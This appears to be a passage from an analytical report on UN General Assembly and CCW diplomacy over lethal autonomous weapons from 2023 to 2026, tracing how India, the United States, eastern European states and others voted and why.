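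Russia's 2023 prediction that the subject would move away from Geneva looked more plausible after this resolution. Human Rights Watch called the consultations a "new forum" and urged governments to attend them with the goal of adopting a treaty. Kmentt wanted the expert group to start negotiating as soon as possible, but he also wanted to build momentum for regulation elsewhere, such as in the General Assembly. Two days of informal discussion could hardly replace the expert group, but they might weaken it, depending on what the Assembly did next.

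### India's move to abstention

India (2024) explained individual votes but did not say why it had changed its vote from no to abstention. It repeated its objection to parallel processes, and for that reason abstained on operative paragraphs 7 and 9, which created the consultations and placed them in New York. It again opposed preambular paragraph 4, on much the same grounds as in 2023.

India also explained its vote against the paragraph on international law, which it had not done in 2023. It said that human rights law and international criminal law were outside the committee's remit. This confirms that India objected to those two branches of law rather than to the idea that law applies to autonomous weapons. But India was not entirely consistent, because it supported the paragraph noting the Human Rights Council's resolution. It had opposed a similar one in 2023.

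In the 2024 paragraph votes, India supported 15 of the 19 paragraphs, including the one on the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty, and opposed only two. In 2023 it had supported none of the operative paragraphs. Its opposition softened even as the resolution became more ambitious, so the New York talks cannot have been its main concern. India voted for the next draft in the committee and acknowledged the sponsors' efforts to meet its concerns (India, 2025).

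### The United States and its partners

The United States abstained on only one paragraph, about the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty, and voted for everything else, including all five paragraphs on the consultations. In 2023, however, it had said it would not support a parallel process. Apparently it either did not regard two days of informal consultations as such a process, or accepted them to keep treaty negotiations out of the resolution. Human Rights Watch's account of American opposition to a negotiating mandate would fit the second explanation.

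The six governments that had submitted the 2023 draft articles with the United States split on L.77. Japan and the United Kingdom supported every paragraph, while Australia voted as the United States did. Canada and South Korea voted for the full text but abstained on the consultations and the treaty paragraph. South Korea also abstained on the application of international law. Poland opposed the consultations and abstained on the full text.

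In Geneva, all seven had proposed the same approach to the law, so their votes in New York are a poor guide to what rules they wanted. The vote depended more on whether a government thought the consultations would help the Geneva talks or compete with them, and on how much it cared.

### Investment as a possible motive

After listing the opponents and abstainers, Human Rights Watch wrote that many of them "have been investing heavily in military applications of artificial intelligence" to develop autonomous weapons. It did not name these states or say that investment had decided their votes. In their explanations, neither Russia nor India gave such programmes as a reason, although Russia defended the military advantages of autonomous weapons and India spoke of balancing "military necessity and humanitarian imperatives".

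States with large weapons programmes have an interest in avoiding restrictions on them, and this probably influenced Russia, China and Israel. But investment alone does not explain how states voted. Stop Killer Robots cited both the American and the Russian weapons programmes as evidence of competition for military advantage, yet those two governments voted in opposite ways. Investment also explains little about the positions of Fiji and Nicaragua.

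The eastern European case is harder to judge. Ukraine had been fighting a full-scale Russian invasion since February 2022, and the other five states border Russia or Ukraine. A government that thinks it may need autonomous weapons to defend itself has reason to be wary of talks that could lead to a ban. On the day of the committee vote, all six also abstained on a resolution supporting the treaty against cluster munitions, as did the United States and 31 other states.

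The war alone cannot explain the timing, because it had lasted almost two years when the six voted yes in December 2023. The text changed more than their security situation did. The war and the new text may have acted together, since a report posed little threat to anyone's weapons, whereas a meeting that campaigners hoped to turn into treaty talks might. Without statements from the six governments, it is impossible to tell from the votes whether they were protecting the Geneva process, their own freedom to develop weapons, or both.

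### The consultations in New York

The consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. The Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC gave opening speeches, and then the expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, gave a briefing. Later sessions covered legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions.

Several states that had opposed the consultations or abstained on them still spoke at them. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists Russia, China, India, Iran and Israel as speakers, as well as the United States. It does not list any of the six eastern European abstainers as speaking individually, but the European Union spoke, and Australia spoke for a group of states.

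All six governments on the list spoke in the session with the expert group's chair, which covered the work in Geneva. Only Russia spoke again, in the session on law. None of the six is listed as a speaker in the sessions on humanitarian, security, technological or ethical questions, where Austria, Mexico, Ireland, Costa Rica and El Salvador were among the most frequent speakers. Stop Killer Robots had hoped the New York talks would give more time to ethics and human rights than the CCW did. They did, but the main military powers took little part in that discussion.

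## The 2025 and 2026 votes and the change in the United States position

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts had a mandate until 2026 to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning the main points that rules on autonomous weapons would contain. The mandate left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. In resolution 80/57, the General Assembly called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations", and that phrase caused most of the disagreement over the resolution.

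According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), 96 states attended the consultations in New York in May 2025, but the new resolution, unlike its predecessor, did not provide for any. It only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges", without specifying where or how, and put the subject on the Assembly's 2026 agenda. Stop Killer Robots called this "a modest approach" and was disappointed that the Assembly had not called for immediate treaty negotiations.

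The draft, L.41, had 31 sponsors, three more than in 2024. As in 2024, none of them was a nuclear-armed state. When Austria introduced the draft, it told the committee that a legal framework "with clear red lines" remained a priority, so its own aims went further than the text.

### More opponents but fewer abstainers

The First Committee was due to vote on 4 November 2025, but shortly beforehand Austria noticed editing errors in two paragraphs and asked for a corrected version. The committee approved the corrected draft on 6 November by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Statements in the United Nations' *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, show that Israel and Russia voted no and China abstained. Two days earlier, the United States had said it would vote no and Iran had said it would abstain. The other two opponents were probably among Belarus, Burundi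 and North Korea, which all voted no in the plenary.

The plenary adopted the resolution on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, and the abstainers as Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

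The table compares these votes with the plenary vote of December 2024. "Yes or non-voting" means that a state neither voted against the resolution nor abstained.

| State | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | No |
| Israel | Abstention | No |
| Burundi | Yes or non-voting | No |
| Argentina | Yes or non-voting | Abstention |
| Estonia, Fiji, India, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Syria, Ukraine | Abstention | Yes or non-voting |
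| Belarus, North Korea, Russia | No | No |
| China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye | Abstention | Abstention |

The number of no votes doubled from three to six, the most in any of the three plenary votes, while abstentions fell from 15 to 7. Two fewer states voted yes than in 2024, but seven fewer took part, so the yes share rose from 90.2 percent to 92.7 percent (164 of 177).

The resolution thus lost the support of the United States in the same year that it reached its highest yes share in the plenary.

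### Eastern Europe and India move towards the resolution

Of the six eastern European states that abstained in 2024, only Poland abstained again. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania joined Poland and ten other states in a statement that welcomed much of the draft, so they probably voted yes. Ukraine did not join the statement, but it voted on two outer space resolutions on the day of the plenary vote, so it was probably present and voted yes too.

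In 2024 these governments had objected mainly to the New York consultations. The 2025 text created no new consultations, and most of the objectors supported the resolution again, which suggests that the consultations were the real obstacle.

Their votes on landmines make it less likely that concern about Russia decided their votes on autonomous weapons. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025), Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all cited the threat from Russia and the needs of national defence as reasons for leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. Lithuania had already left the treaty on cluster munitions. The three Baltic states thought their security was getting worse, so the same concern should have kept them abstaining on autonomous weapons. The comparison has limits, because the mine treaty prohibits weapons that these states want to use, whereas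 resolution 80/57 prohibited nothing.

India, which had abstained in 2024, voted yes in committee in 2025, and two changes to the text were probably concessions to it. The paragraph on international law no longer mentioned international criminal law, which India had said was outside the committee's remit. The paragraph on an arms race now referred to effects on "international peace and security", and the corrected version did not include the concept of regional stability, which India had objected to in 2023.

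No state voted against either paragraph in 2025, although India had opposed both in the two previous years. India still abstained on the paragraph about international law because the text mentioned human rights law. It reported no other abstention, so it presumably supported the call to complete the elements, while pointing out that the expert group was drafting them "without prejudging" the nature of the instrument.

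### The dispute over "future negotiations"

The United States, Iran and Russia requested votes on the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will. States voted separately on 11 paragraphs and kept all of them. Operative paragraph 3, which contains the words about future negotiations, met the most opposition, with votes of 135 to 5 with 13 abstentions in the committee and 138 to 5 with 14 abstentions in the plenary. The paragraph that mentioned the New York consultations had only one opponent but drew 15 abstentions at each stage.

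Russia said that operative paragraph 3 was an attempt to revise the expert group's mandate by making negotiations its ultimate goal. It said the sponsors had quoted only the parts of the mandate that suited them. Russia also repeated its earlier arguments against new law and against a role for the General Assembly. It voted against five paragraphs, down from ten in 2024, and abstained on the other six.

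Israel, which had abstained in both previous years, gave much the same reason for voting no. It objected to "prejudgment language" that it said implied the expert group's work would lead to discussions on a legal framework. It thought this would damage the cooperative spirit in Geneva.

The objection has some basis, because the part of the mandate that delegations quoted in the debate mentions elements and "other possible measures" but not negotiations. However, states have to negotiate any international instrument, and operative paragraph 3 did not require the result to be a treaty. The suspicion about the sponsors' intentions was better founded, because the preamble noted the Secretary-General's calls for a legally binding instrument and Austria openly wanted a legal framework.

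China, which abstained, still objected that the draft broadened the subject by ignoring lethality, and it did not want to disrupt the expert group. But it said that states should agree on what defines these weapons and then negotiate a legally binding instrument, so, unlike Russia and Israel, it did not object to where the process might lead. Iran also complained about unclear definitions and preferred the expert group.

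Türkiye and Poland were among the 15 states in the joint statement, but both abstained. Argentina, Belarus, Burundi, Nicaragua, North Korea and Saudi Arabia are not listed among the states that explained their votes on L.41.

### Why the United States voted no

The United States explained its vote on 4 November, saying it had "voted against" the draft, although the committee had just postponed the vote. According to the UN record, it said it strongly supported the expert group and wanted all CCW parties to reach a consensus outcome in 2026. It opposed the resolution because operative paragraph 3 and preambular paragraph 7 did "not reflect what has been agreed to in the CCW". It also criticised the resolution for endorsing the New York consultations, which it called "not helpful", and for bringing the subject back in 2026, before anyone knew the result of that year's CCW review conference.

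Two of these complaints do not explain the change well. In 2024 the United States voted for all five paragraphs on the consultations and for putting the subject on the 2025 agenda, although the expert group was already working then. It may have been disappointed by the consultations, but the new resolution did not order any more.

The wording on future negotiations is a better explanation, because it was closer to a commitment than anything the United States had supported before. But governments with very similar views accepted it. All six that had submitted the 2023 draft articles with the United States joined the 15-state joint statement, which the United Kingdom read out. The 15 insisted that any future negotiations take place in the CCW and "not prejudge the nature of their outcome", but they thanked Austria for its constructive approach. None of the six voted no in the plenary, and only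 Poland abstained.

The United States did not join the statement. It could have abstained, or voted yes and recorded its reservations, as it had done in 2023. Its objection to the text was therefore probably real but not enough to explain a no vote. A new administration had also taken office in January 2025, and its votes on other subjects show that American policy at the UN had changed.

### Military AI and other disarmament resolutions

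The closest comparison to resolution 80/57 on autonomous weapons is a resolution on artificial intelligence in the military domain, led by the Netherlands and South Korea. It covered the military use of AI in general and proposed three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. The plenary adopted it on the same day as resolution 80/57, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia voted against it. All five also opposed resolution 80/57, as did Belarus, which abstained on the military AI resolution.

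The American explanation here was much broader. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), the United States said that the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It argued that the resolution could be the first step towards a global regime with centralised control over AI and over American forces. It said such a regime would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. It was willing to discuss the subject with other countries outside the UN.

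Three days of discussion would not impose any controls, so this argument was about where the resolution might lead, much like Russia's argument against the first resolution on autonomous weapons. In 2024 the United States had accepted the consultations in New York, but a year later it voted against a comparable meeting on military AI in Geneva. The wording of operative paragraph 3 cannot explain that change, because the paragraph is in a different resolution.

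A third resolution, on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, is weaker evidence of a change in the United States position. The United States voted no, but so did France and the United Kingdom, and 44 states abstained, so opposition to the text was not specific to the new American policy.

The United States also opposed several texts unrelated to AI. It cast the committee's only votes against the report of the UN Disarmament Commission, which it described as paralysed, and against a resolution on environmental norms in arms control. After years of abstaining on the cluster munitions treaty resolution, it voted no because the text criticised states for leaving the treaty. It repeatedly called for shorter meetings and lower costs, but it did not cite cost as a reason for opposing L.41.

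The United States still supported some UN disarmament processes. It supported the annual resolution on the CCW and joined the consensus on a new permanent UN mechanism on information security. The CCW decides by consensus, and Cuba and Iran both said the new mechanism does too. This suggests that the United States was more comfortable with processes in which it could block a decision than with resolutions that a majority could pass over its objections. The Disarmament Commission fits this pattern less well, because the United States complained about the commission's difficulty in reaching consensus.

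The no vote on autonomous weapons was thus part of a wider change in American policy, but the United States also had an argument specific to these weapons. It did not repeat its statement about UN control of AI when it explained its vote on L.41. Most plausibly, the wording on negotiations gave it a reason to object, and its new distrust of UN resolutions made it less willing than its partners to overlook that wording. The votes cannot show whether it would have supported a milder text.

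### The 2026 committee vote

In late October 2026 the First Committee adopted a fourth text on autonomous weapons. It received 163 votes in favour, according to the title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. It is unclear which states voted no or abstained, what reasons they gave, how the text differed from resolution 80/57 and whether the plenary has voted on it.

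The total was seven higher than in the 2025 committee vote and close to the 2023 total of 164. The increase may reflect higher turnout rather than greater support, since only 169 states voted in the committee in 2025, compared with 177 in each of the two previous years.

Only the roll-call can show whether the United States voted no again. One of its 2025 objections still applied, because the committee voted about three weeks before the CCW review conference, without knowing the conference's outcome. By then, however, the expert group had finished its work.

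### What the same states did in Geneva

On 5 September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 states had reached consensus in the Dutch-chaired expert group, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The figure seems to count the CCW's whole membership. Letting a text pass by consensus is weaker support than voting for it.

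Even so, Russia, Israel and the United States let the group complete the task that resolution 80/57 had urged it to finish. This is consistent with their position in New York, where all three claimed to support the group but objected to the Assembly's attempt to direct it. It also weakens Russia's warning since 2023 that the resolutions would undermine the group, because the group reached agreement after the Assembly had adopted three of them.

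In November, the CCW's review conference considered whether to turn the agreed elements into binding rules. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres urged delegates in a video message to move towards negotiating a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The conference instead agreed to continue talks and develop regulations by 2028, leaving open whether these would be legally binding.

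CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The summary of an Associated Press report that Arab News carried under the same headline mentions only Russia, so the evidence about the American role is thinner. If both countries did resist a binding commitment, they acted in line with their 2025 votes. Their opposition had blocked nothing at the Assembly in New York, but either country could block an agreement in Geneva.

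The American position on a treaty seems to have changed much less than the American vote. The United States considered treaty negotiations premature even when it voted yes in 2023, and it continued to support the expert group and the search for a consensus outcome when it voted no in 2025. The clearest change was in its attitude to the General Assembly's involvement.

Many states that voted yes were also more cautious in Geneva than in their General Assembly votes. In September 2025, 42 states said jointly that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft. By August 2026 the number had passed 70, including 66 CCW parties, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). That was still less than half the number of states that had voted for resolution 80/57.
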